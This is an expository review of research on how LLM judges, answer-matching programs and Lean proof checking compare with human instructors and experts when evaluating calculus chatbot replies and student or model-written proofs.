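Suppose a student asks why a series converges, and the chatbot names the right test but doesn't check its conditions. An instructor could reasonably rate this answer fully correct but incomplete. The LLM judge, following its instructions, could give it a zero for correctness because the omission leaves the argument unclear. Their correctness scores would then differ widely, even though both penalized the same omission.

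This could explain some of the 10 false alarms, and a course could easily test that by rewriting the score levels and running the judge again. It can't explain the 6 false passes, because extra criteria give the judge more reasons to lower a score, and those replies still got full marks. The judge either missed the mistakes or detected them and didn't lower the score for them.

### Intent and the comparison with the instructor

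The judge's scores for relevance and completeness often differed from the instructors' by one point. Barghorn and colleagues think the judge had trouble distinguishing good answers from nearly perfect ones, because the difference can depend on whether an explanation helps the student or whether an omission is critical. This explanation is reasonable for relevance, because the instructors also had trouble agreeing on it.

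The LLM judge doesn't work for intent alignment. Barghorn and colleagues conclude that judging intent still requires human expertise, but the instructors agreed with each other about intent on 45 of 50 questions, one fewer than for correctness. Chance agreement is also less likely for intent, because fewer than half of the replies got the top rating, compared with three quarters for correctness. Even if a bare majority had counted as agreement, random raters would have agreed on only about two thirds of the questions, assuming that partial alignment and misalignment were equally common. The instructors seem to share a standard that the LLM judge did not apply.

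The instructor's answer should have helped the judge here, if the intent prompt included it as the correctness prompt did. When an instructor replies to a long question with one sentence of confirmation, the short reply is a clue to what the student needed. A judge that uses the instructor's answer only to check the mathematics would miss that clue.

The judge differed most from the instructors when comparing the chatbot's reply with the course instructor's answer. Barghorn and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of capturing an individual instructor's preferences. But the five raters agreed with each other on this comparison for 43 of 50 questions, so much of what they valued can't have been one person's preference. They agreed least on the hard questions (11 of 15), where there may be more than one good way to help.

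### Easy, medium and hard questions

On average, the judge and the instructors agreed most on easy and hard questions. On medium questions, the judge was stricter than most of the instructors, especially about relevance and completeness.

The judge was harshest, relative to the instructors, on medium questions. This is odd, because the instructors thought the chatbot did best on those and found its long explanations most useful there. On easy questions it explained too much, and on hard ones it often identified the right topic without going deep enough. A course that used the judge's scores to decide which questions the chatbot could handle alone might underestimate it on medium questions, the most common kind.

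Human disagreement doesn't explain the pattern well either. The instructors agreed about correctness on 19 of the 20 medium questions and about completeness on 17. One possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that the judge and the instructors treat detail differently. On an easy question, both can recognize that three paragraphs are too many. On a medium question, the instructors may see the same three paragraphs as support for a student who is stuck, while the judge may count them as extra because the instructor's short answer doesn't contain them.

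The evidence on difficulty is limited. The comparison appears to be between average scores, and two raters can have the same average while disagreeing about which replies are good. Barghorn and colleagues also observe that the judge would agree with at least one of the instructors, but this is easy to achieve when there are five. If the instructors' ratings of a reply cover two of the three levels, a judge that picks a level at random will match at least one of them two thirds of the time.

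### What happened on the live forum

The chatbot went live in the autumn of 2025. Its replies appeared almost immediately, labelled as coming from a model, and the course instructor reviewed each one within 24 hours. By 25 November, 154 students had asked 569 questions.

The instructor deleted 44.7% of the replies, left 27.6% up with an added comment, and left 26.3% up unchanged. The instructor edited only 1.4%, because fixing a reply often took more effort than writing a new one. The deletion rate equals the rate of full intent alignment in the test only by coincidence.

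In interviews, the instructor said poor fit was a more common reason for deletion than factual errors. That may explain why these numbers look bad even though the chatbot was fully correct three quarters of the time in the test.

If 12.7% of the live replies were incorrect, as in the test, and the instructor deleted all of them, errors would account for only about 28% of the deletions. A perfect judge of correctness would have approved the other 72%. The true share could be quite different, because the live questions were not the test questions and the team kept changing the system during the semester. It added a step that converts photos of students' notes into text, and another that sorts questions by type and gives the chatbot a different prompt for each. There is also no reported count of the reasons for deletion, and one instructor made all of the decisions. Even so, the interviews and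 the test results both suggest that correctness is a poor guide to which replies an instructor will keep.

The mix of questions may be part of the reason. Only 9% of the test questions asked for hints, which the chatbot handled badly. In the survey, 36% of students said they had asked for hints on starting an exercise, and 36% said they had asked for hints on continuing one. These are shares of students, not questions, so they don't show that hint requests were more common on the live forum. But they suggest that a test set with few hint requests could overstate the chatbot's performance.

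Students were happier with the replies than the instructors were. Of the 105 students in the survey, 61% said the replies matched their requests well, and another 20% said they matched perfectly. Students know better than any rater what they wanted, but they were rating the whole service from memory, and they may not know when a full explanation has taught them less than a hint would have. Their preferences also differed. Among the 54 who wrote comments, about a third liked detailed, step-by-step explanations, and about a third preferred short hints.

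EPFL's *AI Tutors in Ed Discussion Forums* describes tutors in eight courses, including calculus, with settings for both problems. A professor can have replies sent immediately or held for the teaching team to review, and can choose between direct answers and hints. Holding replies would keep students from reading the ones that an instructor later deletes, but students would lose the immediate answers that 70% of those surveyed said saved them time. The choice between answers and hints is harder to make for a whole course, because the right kind of help on the calculus forum varied from question to question.

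Barghorn and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers one course at one university and that its criteria come from one instructor and a small group of raters. They do not assume that the results carry over to other subjects, because mathematics has clearer right answers than many of them. Students may also have made themselves look better in the survey, for example by overstating how often they check the chatbot's replies. The researchers describe the judge as a direct application of GPT-4o, without more advanced methods. They suggest calibrating a judge on a small set of careful human ratings, or asking instructors to rate only the replies for which the judge's ratings are uncertain or inconsistent. The second idea would help with the six false passes only if the judge's ratings of them had been uncertain or inconsistent.

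## Can an evaluator tell whether the mathematics is right?

The judge in the EPFL course apparently gave full marks to nearly a third of the incorrect replies. An evaluator should do better when a question has a definite answer, such as a limit, an integral or the solutions of an equation, because it can check the reply against that answer. Proofs and conceptual questions rarely have a single answer to check against.

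### Comparing final answers

*U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,100 problems from university courses in the United States. In one, a particle has position s(t) = 2t³ − 3t² − 12t + 8, and the student must find when it speeds up, which happens when velocity and acceleration have the same sign. The algebra gives the intervals (−1, 1/2) and (2, ∞), but students often forget that time can't be negative, so the correct answer is (0, 1/2) and (2, ∞).

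Exact matching would reject "0 < t < 1/2 or t > 2", which is the same answer in different notation. Numeric extraction compares only the numbers in the reply, which suits questions whose answer is a single number. On this problem, a program that compared only the last number would accept both the correct answer and the one that fails to exclude negative time, because the last number in each is 2.

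A symbolic checker could tell these two answers apart, but it can still reject a correct one. For example, a student might integrate sin 2x and get sin²x + C when the reference answer is −½ cos 2x + C. Both are right. If the checker ignores the constants C and subtracts one expression from the other, it gets 1/2 instead of zero and reports a mistake, unless its rules allow antiderivatives to differ by a constant.

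Finding and parsing the answer is more difficult. Chernyshev and colleagues ran a formal equivalence checker on solutions from four language models. They accepted the matches it found but drew no conclusion when it found none, because the program might have extracted the wrong expression or failed to convert it. Human experts had to label these unmatched solutions, which made up about 40% of the total.

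An LLM judge can read any notation, but it may reject equivalent forms. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4 whether a model's answer equalled the answer from an algebra tutoring program, and allowed it to reply only "True" or "False". GPT-4 rejected √4 when the reference was 2, and 2/4 when the reference was 0.5. The researchers found 25 wrong verdicts, which is 4.5% of the 550 answers, although the paper gives 6.3%. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and could not reason before answering here, so the error rate is out of date. Whether an equivalent form should be accepted still depends on the exercise, because √4 is a poor answer if the task was to simplify √4.

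Recent projects combine the methods. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) matches mathematical answers symbolically and uses an LLM judge only if the reference answer is a description that no matcher can verify. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) gives the judge a larger role, using it to re-examine answers that the symbolic check rejected and decide whether a competent mathematician would accept them as equivalent.

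Having a judge recheck the answers that a symbolic check rejects removes false alarms but not false passes, because the judge never receives the answers the check accepted. That trade-off is sensible when only the final answer matters, but in a tutoring reply the final answer may be one line out of thirty.

### The same dialogues at 42% and 81%

The choice of scoring method can change a result more than the choice of chatbot. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *MisconceptDialogue*, had five small language models tutor a simulated student, played by GPT-5-mini. The student held an assigned misconception, for example that √a·√b = √(ab) also works for negative numbers. After up to five turns of tutoring, it had to solve a new problem that tested the same idea. The researchers scored its solutions from all 2,250 dialogues in three ways.

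| Scoring method | Dialogues counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 42.1% |
| Numeric extraction | 45.8% |
| LLM judge (GPT-5-mini) | 81.3% |

Judges from two other companies gave 75.4% and 78.2%, so the gap doesn't come from one lenient model. The best and worst tutors differed by less than seven percentage points under the GPT-5-mini judge.

In 949 dialogues, the judge passed a solution that exact matching had failed. In 222 of these, the student had given the right number in a form that the matcher missed. The other 727 also failed numeric extraction, and the judge passed them because it accepted a paraphrase or gave credit for the reasoning. Its instructions were to look for conceptual understanding, even if the student made an arithmetic slip. A student who sets up an integral properly and then multiplies wrongly therefore passes the judge but fails the matcher. Both verdicts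 are defensible, because the judge assesses understanding and the matcher checks the final answer.

Three people also rated 200 of the dialogues, and Lee and colleagues used kappa to measure how well each method agreed with the majority rating. On 100 dialogues that another model had selected for their quality, exact matching had a kappa of 0.175, while four LLM judges reached 0.79 to 0.91. On 100 borderline dialogues, the judges reached 0.74 to 0.87. The raters, like the judges, were told to look for understanding and not just a matching number, which put exact matching at a disadvantage.

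The people agreed with each other much less, with average kappas of 0.51 and 0.55. A majority is easier to agree with than an individual, so this doesn't mean the judges are better than people.

A judge can agree with human raters on nearly every dialogue and still miss some of the failures. On the higher-quality set, GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 97 of 100 dialogues, but the majority had failed only 12 students, and the judge passed 2 of them. One of the two had to integrate by parts, a method that splits the integrand into two factors, u and dv. The student chose u = cos x and dv = x³ dx, which makes the integral harder. The judge gave credit for applying the formula correctly, while the human raters saw that the student still couldn't choose the factors sensibly.

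The single false alarm was on a continuity problem. The student correctly found that (sin x)/x tends to 1 as x tends to 0, noted that the function's value at 0 was 2, and concluded that the function was discontinuous there. The judge failed the solution because part of the argument for the limit was incomplete. The human raters accepted it because the student had understood that a limit can differ from the function's value.

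All of these figures measure a simulated student's understanding after tutoring, not the correctness of the tutor's answers. The student may solve the last problem despite a tutor's mistake, or fail it after a flawless explanation. The only finding that carries over to a course chatbot is that an LLM judge given the problem and the correct answer can interpret a free-text solution far better than a string matcher can.

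### A policy chatbot and a generous judge

An LLM judge did much worse in a different university setting. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) introduces JAMN Bot, which answers students' questions about postponing an exam. The bot searches a small collection of policy documents and gives the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes the reply. Three people and the judge, GPT-5.4, scored replies to 43 questions for correctness and groundedness (whether the documents support the reply).

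The judge gave an average correctness score of 1.44 out of 2, compared with 1.24 from human raters. Its agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.144 for correctness and 0.400 for groundedness.

| | Lee and colleagues | Farinas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge scored | A simulated student's solution | A chatbot's reply about exam policy |
| What the judge had to compare it with | The correct answer | The passages that the chatbot had retrieved |
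| Scale | Yes or no | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Kappa with the human consensus | 0.74 to 0.91 | 0.144 (correctness), 0.400 (groundedness) |
| Average kappa between two people | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.60 (correctness), 0.87 (groundedness) |

A model acting as a judge can check an integral by working it out itself. It can't deduce how a particular university handles a missed exam, so it has to rely on the material it receives to check an answer about that.

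Farinas and colleagues wrote a correct answer to each question, but they describe giving the judge only the retrieved passages, which may explain much of the weak result for correctness. The passages are what a judge needs to assess groundedness. They are less useful for correctness, because the search failed to find a passage with the answer for 4 of the 36 questions that the documents could answer. A reply to one of those four could match its passages and still be wrong.

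The scale also made agreement harder. Even the people often disagreed about whether to give a 1 or a 2 for correctness. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by counting "partial" understanding as a failure, which left only two categories.

The judge's kappa was higher for groundedness than for correctness, but people also found groundedness easier to agree about. The judge fell short of the agreement between two people by almost the same amount on both properties, 0.46 for correctness and 0.47 for groundedness.

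The judge's kappa for correctness also changed a great deal when the replies changed. The deployed chatbot ran on a compressed model, which stores numbers less precisely to run on cheap hardware. When Farinas and colleagues repeated the test with the uncompressed version, kappa for correctness rose from 0.144 to 0.463, and the judge matched the human score on 30 of the 43 replies, up from 18. Kappa for groundedness hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the judge's scores match human scores more closely when the replies are better, but the two versions also ran on different software, and 43 replies are too few to settle the question.

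Either way, the automated judge detected much less of the difference between the two versions than people did. A university that relied on the judge would have underestimated what it lost by choosing the cheaper model.

Questions in a calculus course can also resemble policy questions. For example, a judge can only know from the course's documents whether students may use l'Hôpital's rule in week four.

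### Judging with and without a reference answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested, mainly in business and finance, whether LLM judges can grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with answers, and graded 1,200 language model responses to these questions and to part of an existing test set. Without a correct reference answer, the LLM judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges an expert's answer largely solved the problem.

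However, the reference answer has to be correct. The existing test set MT-Bench came with reference answers for its judges, and *No Free Labels* reports correcting some of them by hand. If a course has a language model write its references to save instructors' time, those references may contain the same mistakes as the replies being judged.

For first-year calculus, an evaluator's inability to solve the question is less of a problem than it used to be. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, solved 93.1% of the text problems in U-MATH, and newer models are stronger. It is still a problem for courses that run a small model on their own machines for privacy or to save money. Photos and graphs may also be a problem, since students post photos of their notes and the best result on U-MATH's problems with images was 58.5%.

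Solving a problem and judging a solution are also different skills. To study judging separately, Chernyshev and colleagues built a second test, μ-MATH, from 271 of their problems. They chose problems whose solutions are hard to assess and collected four solutions to each, 1,084 in all. Each judging model received the problem, the reference answer and one solution. The models below have all been superseded, but their results show how differently two good solvers can behave as judges.

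| Judge | Text problems it solved | Wrong solutions it caught | Right solutions it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9% | 85.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 68.7% | 66.8% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.2% | 70.8% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3% | 92.2% | 77.3% |
| o1 | 93.1% | 88.6% | 91.4% |

Although Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 solved about the same number of problems, Gemini accepted 29% of the wrong solutions when used as a judge, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted only 8% but also rejected nearly a quarter of the correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math, which was specially trained in mathematics, solved more problems than GPT-4o but caught fewer errors. GPT-4o, which may have been the EPFL judge, rejected 30% of correct solutions in this test even with a reference answer, though the problems were selected to be difficult for judges.

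The wording of the prompt mattered a lot for some of these judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall score rose from 69.8% to 81.5% when the prompt listed the steps to follow instead of just asking the model to think step by step. The same change made one of the Llama models worse. Models that reason at length before answering were hardly affected, which is a practical reason to use one.

A judge may also disregard a correct reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies judges that rely on prior knowledge instead of the reference provided. The many local conventions in mathematics courses could trigger this. For example, if a course starts the natural numbers at 1 and the judge defaults to 0, the judge might mark a reply wrong for following the lecture notes.

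Without a reference, the usual advice is to have the judge solve the problem first. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the judge to form its own full or partial solution and then compare the response with it. The judge may still make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

The same prompt instructs the judge to reject any answer that lacks detail or is only partial. That rule makes sense for research problems, but on a course forum the judge would reject every good hint. Course staff who used the prompt would need to remove those lines before treating a rejection as a sign of wrong mathematics.

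Another option is to keep a weak judge and use some human ratings to correct its estimate of how often the chatbot is right overall. This doesn't identify which replies are wrong. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than half.

### Right answers with wrong steps

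Even a perfect check of the final answer would miss most of the mistakes in one set of tutoring conversations. Gupta and colleagues had people pose as algebra students and ask five OpenAI models for help with 30 problems each. They told the models to guide the students without giving the answer. Two reviewers read all 150 dialogues.

About 90% of the tutoring dialogues gave good support and 88.6% reached the right final answer, but only 56.6% were correct throughout. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and current models make fewer mistakes, so these percentages are out of date. The gaps between them are still useful for understanding evaluation because they show that a dialogue can give good support or reach the right answer and still contain mistakes.

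Of the dialogues, 133 ended with the right answer, but only about 85 were entirely correct, averaging the two reviewers' counts. At least 48 therefore had the right final answer but a mistake elsewhere. A program that checked only the final answer would have passed those 48, out of about 65 dialogues that contained a mistake.

According to the reviewers' notes, models sometimes made an error in an intermediate step and still reached the right answer. In other cases, they told the student that a correct step was wrong or refused to accept a correct answer. Such a mistake can do harm because a student who had understood the method may now doubt it, and the mistake does not show in the final answer.

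The score for good support doesn't show whether the mathematics is right either. Its rubric covered clarity, feedback, the amount of help, problem-solving strategies and encouragement, and a dialogue needed only 11 out of 20 points to qualify. A clear and encouraging explanation can earn those points even if it contains a false statement.

The reviewers seem to have agreed fairly well on which dialogues were fully correct. Gupta and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.82, although the counts they publish for each reviewer allow at most about 0.76. For o1-preview, one reviewer counted 22 fully correct dialogues and the other counted 15. People also find it demanding to check every line for errors.

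LLM judges can also read the steps, and they seem to do this better when each has one narrow task. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) first tried a single judge that assessed the final answer and the reasoning together, but it agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. The researchers then used one judge for the final answer and four others, each checking for a different kind of reasoning flaw.

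The judge for the final answer agreed almost perfectly with the human labels, and the five judges together reached an F1 of 0.93. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses cases or flags too many. The 80 solutions were development examples, which researchers use while building a system, so the score on new solutions could be lower. The judges were also less reliable when the flaw was subtle.

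Tutoring replies are harder to check step by step than written solutions, because a hint may not contain a complete step. A question such as "what happens if you divide both sides by x?" may guide the student well or lead them to miss the solution x = 0. An evaluator that checks steps therefore has to work out what a reply implies as well as what it states.

### Fluent errors

Reading the reasoning behind an answer helps a judge only if the judge can recognise wrong reasoning. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Their raters, mostly language models, judged each answer first alone and then with the explanation, without seeing a reference answer. The study's score, like balanced accuracy, weights right and wrong answers equally.

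Across seven models, those with the most accurate answers tended to give the explanations that least helped raters judge whether the answer was right. This happened mainly when the answer was wrong. The strongest models made fewer errors than smaller ones, but on school-level word problems raters were less likely to spot them.

Part of the cause may be the way developers train chatbots. Zhu and colleagues followed one small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training and looked at wrong answers that raters had accepted before seeing the explanation. At an early stage, reading the explanation led the raters to reject 72% of these answers. After the model had trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, the figure was 60%. The researchers suggest that this training makes all explanations more fluent, including the wrong ones, and so removes clues that an answer is wrong.

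People were not obviously better at this. In a small study with 19 undergraduates and harder competition problems, the students judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% of the time with one. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, too few to show that explanations do harm. But the explanations did not visibly help these students, and students on a course forum usually have only the explanation to judge by.

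Letting an automated judge write out its working before it gives a verdict takes little compute and can make it more accurate. The LLM raters judged bare answers correctly 55% of the time when they had to respond immediately, and 85% of the time when they could first write up to 256 tokens of working. They also reached about 85% without any working when the answer came with an explanation, but they were then relying on the text they were supposed to check.

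Comparing several solutions can also reveal an error. Zhu and colleagues had a model compare an explanation with alternative solutions to the same problem and rewrite it to point out where they disagreed. The rewritten explanations helped raters on both sets of mathematics problems and for all three models tested, by 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the explanation in a clearer or simpler style did not consistently help.

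A course could apply the same idea without showing students the rewritten text. It could generate a few independent solutions to each question and send a reply to an instructor if the solutions contradict it. This check would miss any mistake that all the solutions share, so using models from more than one company to generate them would be safer.

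## Where do evaluators fail on hard and open-ended questions?

A student's question can be hard to evaluate because the mathematics is difficult, because many answers would be good, or because the question is unclear. Different evaluators fail in each of these cases, and a single scale from easy to hard, like the one in the EPFL study, can't distinguish between them.

Suppose a student asks for a proof that every continuous function on a closed interval [a, b] is uniformly continuous. The statement is precise, but the proof is long for a first course, and putting "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order makes it invalid. A program that compares final answers can't grade the proof because it has no final answer. An LLM judge has to follow the whole argument and may miss such a mistake.

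The question "Why must a differentiable function be continuous?" is mathematically easy, but it has several good answers. One uses the difference quotient, another uses the tangent line, and another explains why the slope would grow without bound at a jump. Text-similarity metrics fail on this question, and so does an LLM judge that uses the instructor's single answer as a checklist.

"Is 1/x continuous?" is an easy question, but the answer depends on the convention used. In most university courses the answer is yes, because 1/x is continuous at every point of its domain, but many school textbooks call it discontinuous at 0. If the reference answer follows one convention and the chatbot's reply follows the other, any evaluator that relies on the reference will wrongly mark the reply as incorrect.

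### Proofs graded by models and by experts

LLM judges do best on competition problems with pass/fail grading. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 people with olympiad experience mark 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. When two people marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human mark 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five runs. A judge that always answered "incorrect" would have matched the human mark about 64% of the time.

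By these figures, GPT-5 is roughly as accurate as the people. If two people make mistakes independently and agree 90.4% of the time, each is wrong about 5% of the time. A judge that matches their marks 89.3% of the time would then be wrong about 6% of the time. That estimate is too low if GPT-5 and the people tend to overlook the same errors, which is plausible because most disagreements between the people arose when one had missed an error.

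Automated judges did worse on university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) collected five models' proofs for 272 upper-undergraduate and early-graduate problems, and 48 experts graded them. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge closest to the experts in most fields, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts' rate, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed.

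The direction of the error depended on the field. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object, two judges scored proofs 0.30 and 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, two others scored about 0.15 too low, apparently because they marked proofs down for skipping routine steps that experts didn't need to see. Calculus also has many routine steps, so a judge of calculus answers may also score too low.

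*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 888 proofs from undergraduate courses, doctoral exams, textbooks and a student contest. The judges received no reference solution. Experts had already decided whether each proof was valid and explained why.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
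| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof but also 62% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught far more errors but rejected a fifth of the valid proofs. In about a quarter of its correct rejections, its explanation did not match the experts' analysis, so an instructor could waste time looking for the wrong mistake. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which repeated runs of another model had disagreed, so judges should do better on ordinary calculus answers, but the difference between lenient and strict judges may well remain.

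Automated evaluators also have difficulty awarding partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The experts agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists what earns or loses points. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. On average, Gemini 3 Pro gave more than a point too much, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave over half a point too little.

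Average grades can hide these problems. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.93 on advanced problems and 0.96 on basic ones, but the paper still recommends that humans verify individual grades. Averages can also mislead. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory proofs, an LLM judge and human experts both marked just over 80% of GPT-5's proofs correct, but the judge passed 27% of Mistral Large 3's proofs and the experts only 12%. A course that used this judge to compare the two models would underestimate how much worse the weaker one was.

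Automated evaluators can grade real coursework too harshly. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared teaching assistants with o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, on 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric level for the quality of the solution 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, which built on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed on 93% of answers, but the model agreed with either group on only 33%. It often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also penalised students for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip.

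### What a marking scheme changes

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) tested how much a reference solution and a marking scheme help an automated judge grade proofs. Experts had graded 435 proofs of competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. The table gives the average distance, in points, between the judge's grade and the experts' grade.

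| Judge | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did, and it corrected much of their overscoring. Without either document, o3 gave 0.92 points too many on average, and with both its average was almost exactly right. Without them, it overscored the worst proofs most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an extra 1.7 points on average. A judge without a scheme apparently has difficulty telling how much progress an unsuccessful attempt has made.

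Part of this improvement comes from giving the judge and the experts the same document. The experts had graded with these marking schemes, and o3 became less accurate when Ma and colleagues gave it a different scheme for the same problem. Instructors therefore need to write down the criteria they actually use, since plausible criteria from elsewhere may not help as much.

Dekoninck and colleagues found that giving judges a reference solution made little difference to pass/fail verdicts. With a reference, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points, while that of the weakest judge they tested this way rose by 4.7 points. A judge can fail a proof after finding one serious error, but to award 3 points out of 7 it has to work out how much credit the completed part deserves. GPT-5 could also solve many of the problems itself, and, as in *No Free Labels*, a reference helps most when the judge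 can't solve the problem.

A cheap judge may be enough when a reference solution is available. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared models' pass/fail verdicts with human grades on 200 olympiad proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, matched the human verdict on 85% of proofs over four runs. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 85.5% and cost about a hundred times as much.

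Grayzel also combined three cheap judges on 1,000 proofs. When a majority vote was enough to pass a proof, about 16% of the bad proofs passed. Requiring all three votes cut this to about 7%, but raised the share of good proofs rejected from 9% to 22%. Even under the stricter rule, about one in seven of the proofs that passed was bad. Two thirds of all the proofs tested were bad, so this proportion would be lower on a forum where most replies are good.

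A judge given detailed instructions may not apply them. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a course-specific rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without proof. A first-year student, for example, gains little from a proof that cites Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem to swap a limit and an integral. The correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' scores was 0.67 with this rubric and 0.69 with a general one. The experts had used only the general rubric, so the correlation doesn't measure how accurately the judge applied the course's rules. But the judge's scores changed so little that the rules probably had a weak effect.

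### What a Lean proof settles

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A person or a model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code. Lean's chief architect explains in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) that a small trusted core, the kernel, checks the proof, and that other programs can check an exported proof independently. If the check succeeds, the formal statement follows from Lean's definitions and axioms, regardless of how long the proof is or how convincing it looks.

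Models can now write Lean proofs of results far beyond first-year calculus. Anthropic's model Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI published a Lean version of its proof that an initially smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. Lean also works for coursework. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where participants formalised solutions to undergraduate exercises.

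A formally proved statement may not be what the student asked about. Lean's mathematics library assigns the derivative a value of 0 wherever a function is not differentiable, so the formal statement "the derivative of |x| at 0 is 0" has a valid Lean proof. A chatbot that told a calculus student this would be wrong, because |x| has no derivative at 0. To catch the mistake, somebody has to compare the formal definition with the one in the course.

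Mathematicians face the same problem with famous theorems. On the Lean community's forum, Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed an attempt at the Navier–Stokes problem that relied on a public formal version Skrivan thought was wrong. Rute (2025) lists simpler things to check in a submitted proof, including whether its author changed the theorem or assumed extra axioms.

Lean doesn't check the English explanation either. A chatbot might use l'Hôpital's rule to prove that (sin x)/x tends to 1 as x tends to 0. The proof would pass in Lean, where the argument is sound because Lean's library defines sine through the exponential function and finds its derivative without this limit. But an instructor in a typical calculus course would be right to reject the explanation as circular, because the course uses this limit to find the derivative of sine.

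A formal proof can also use a different argument from the written explanation, so the explanation may contain a mistake that the proof avoids. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a company whose model translates a problem into Lean and proves it; human mathematicians then write the explanation. A course chatbot's explanation is the part the student reads, so a Lean proof alone would leave much of the reply unchecked.

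A course is much more likely to have trouble with the translation between the student's question and the formal statement than with software bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) does describe one such bug, since patched, that let a spurious proof appear as checked.

### Why can strong mathematicians be poor graders?

A model that can prove research-level theorems has enough knowledge of calculus to grade a first-year answer. The strongest models also rarely misjudge individual logical steps. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with formal solvers on 1,952 of 1,957 steps. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol agreed with a solver on 99.98% of individual claims about whether two programs do the same thing.

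Small error rates add up over a long proof. If a judge has an independent 0.3% chance of misjudging each step, it will make at least one mistake in about 14% of 50-step proofs. That is well below the 27% of invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in Kong and colleagues' test. Informal proofs also leave out steps, which the judge has to reconstruct before it can check them.

Many of the errors GPT-5.5 missed were spread across the argument. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted in one analysis, 74 had reasoning errors, such as circular arguments and unjustified leaps, and 25 were incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps. An omitted case may not make any individual sentence false, so to notice it, a judge has to work out what the whole proof needs.

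Judges also disagree with experts about how much a proof may leave out. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the same analysis, and in 94 of them it treated something acceptable, such as a conventional omission or an equivalent way of stating a result, as a serious error. More mathematical knowledge doesn't settle this question, because the acceptable level of detail depends on the reader. An instructor might require a student to justify each use of the mean value theorem in week five but not in week twelve.

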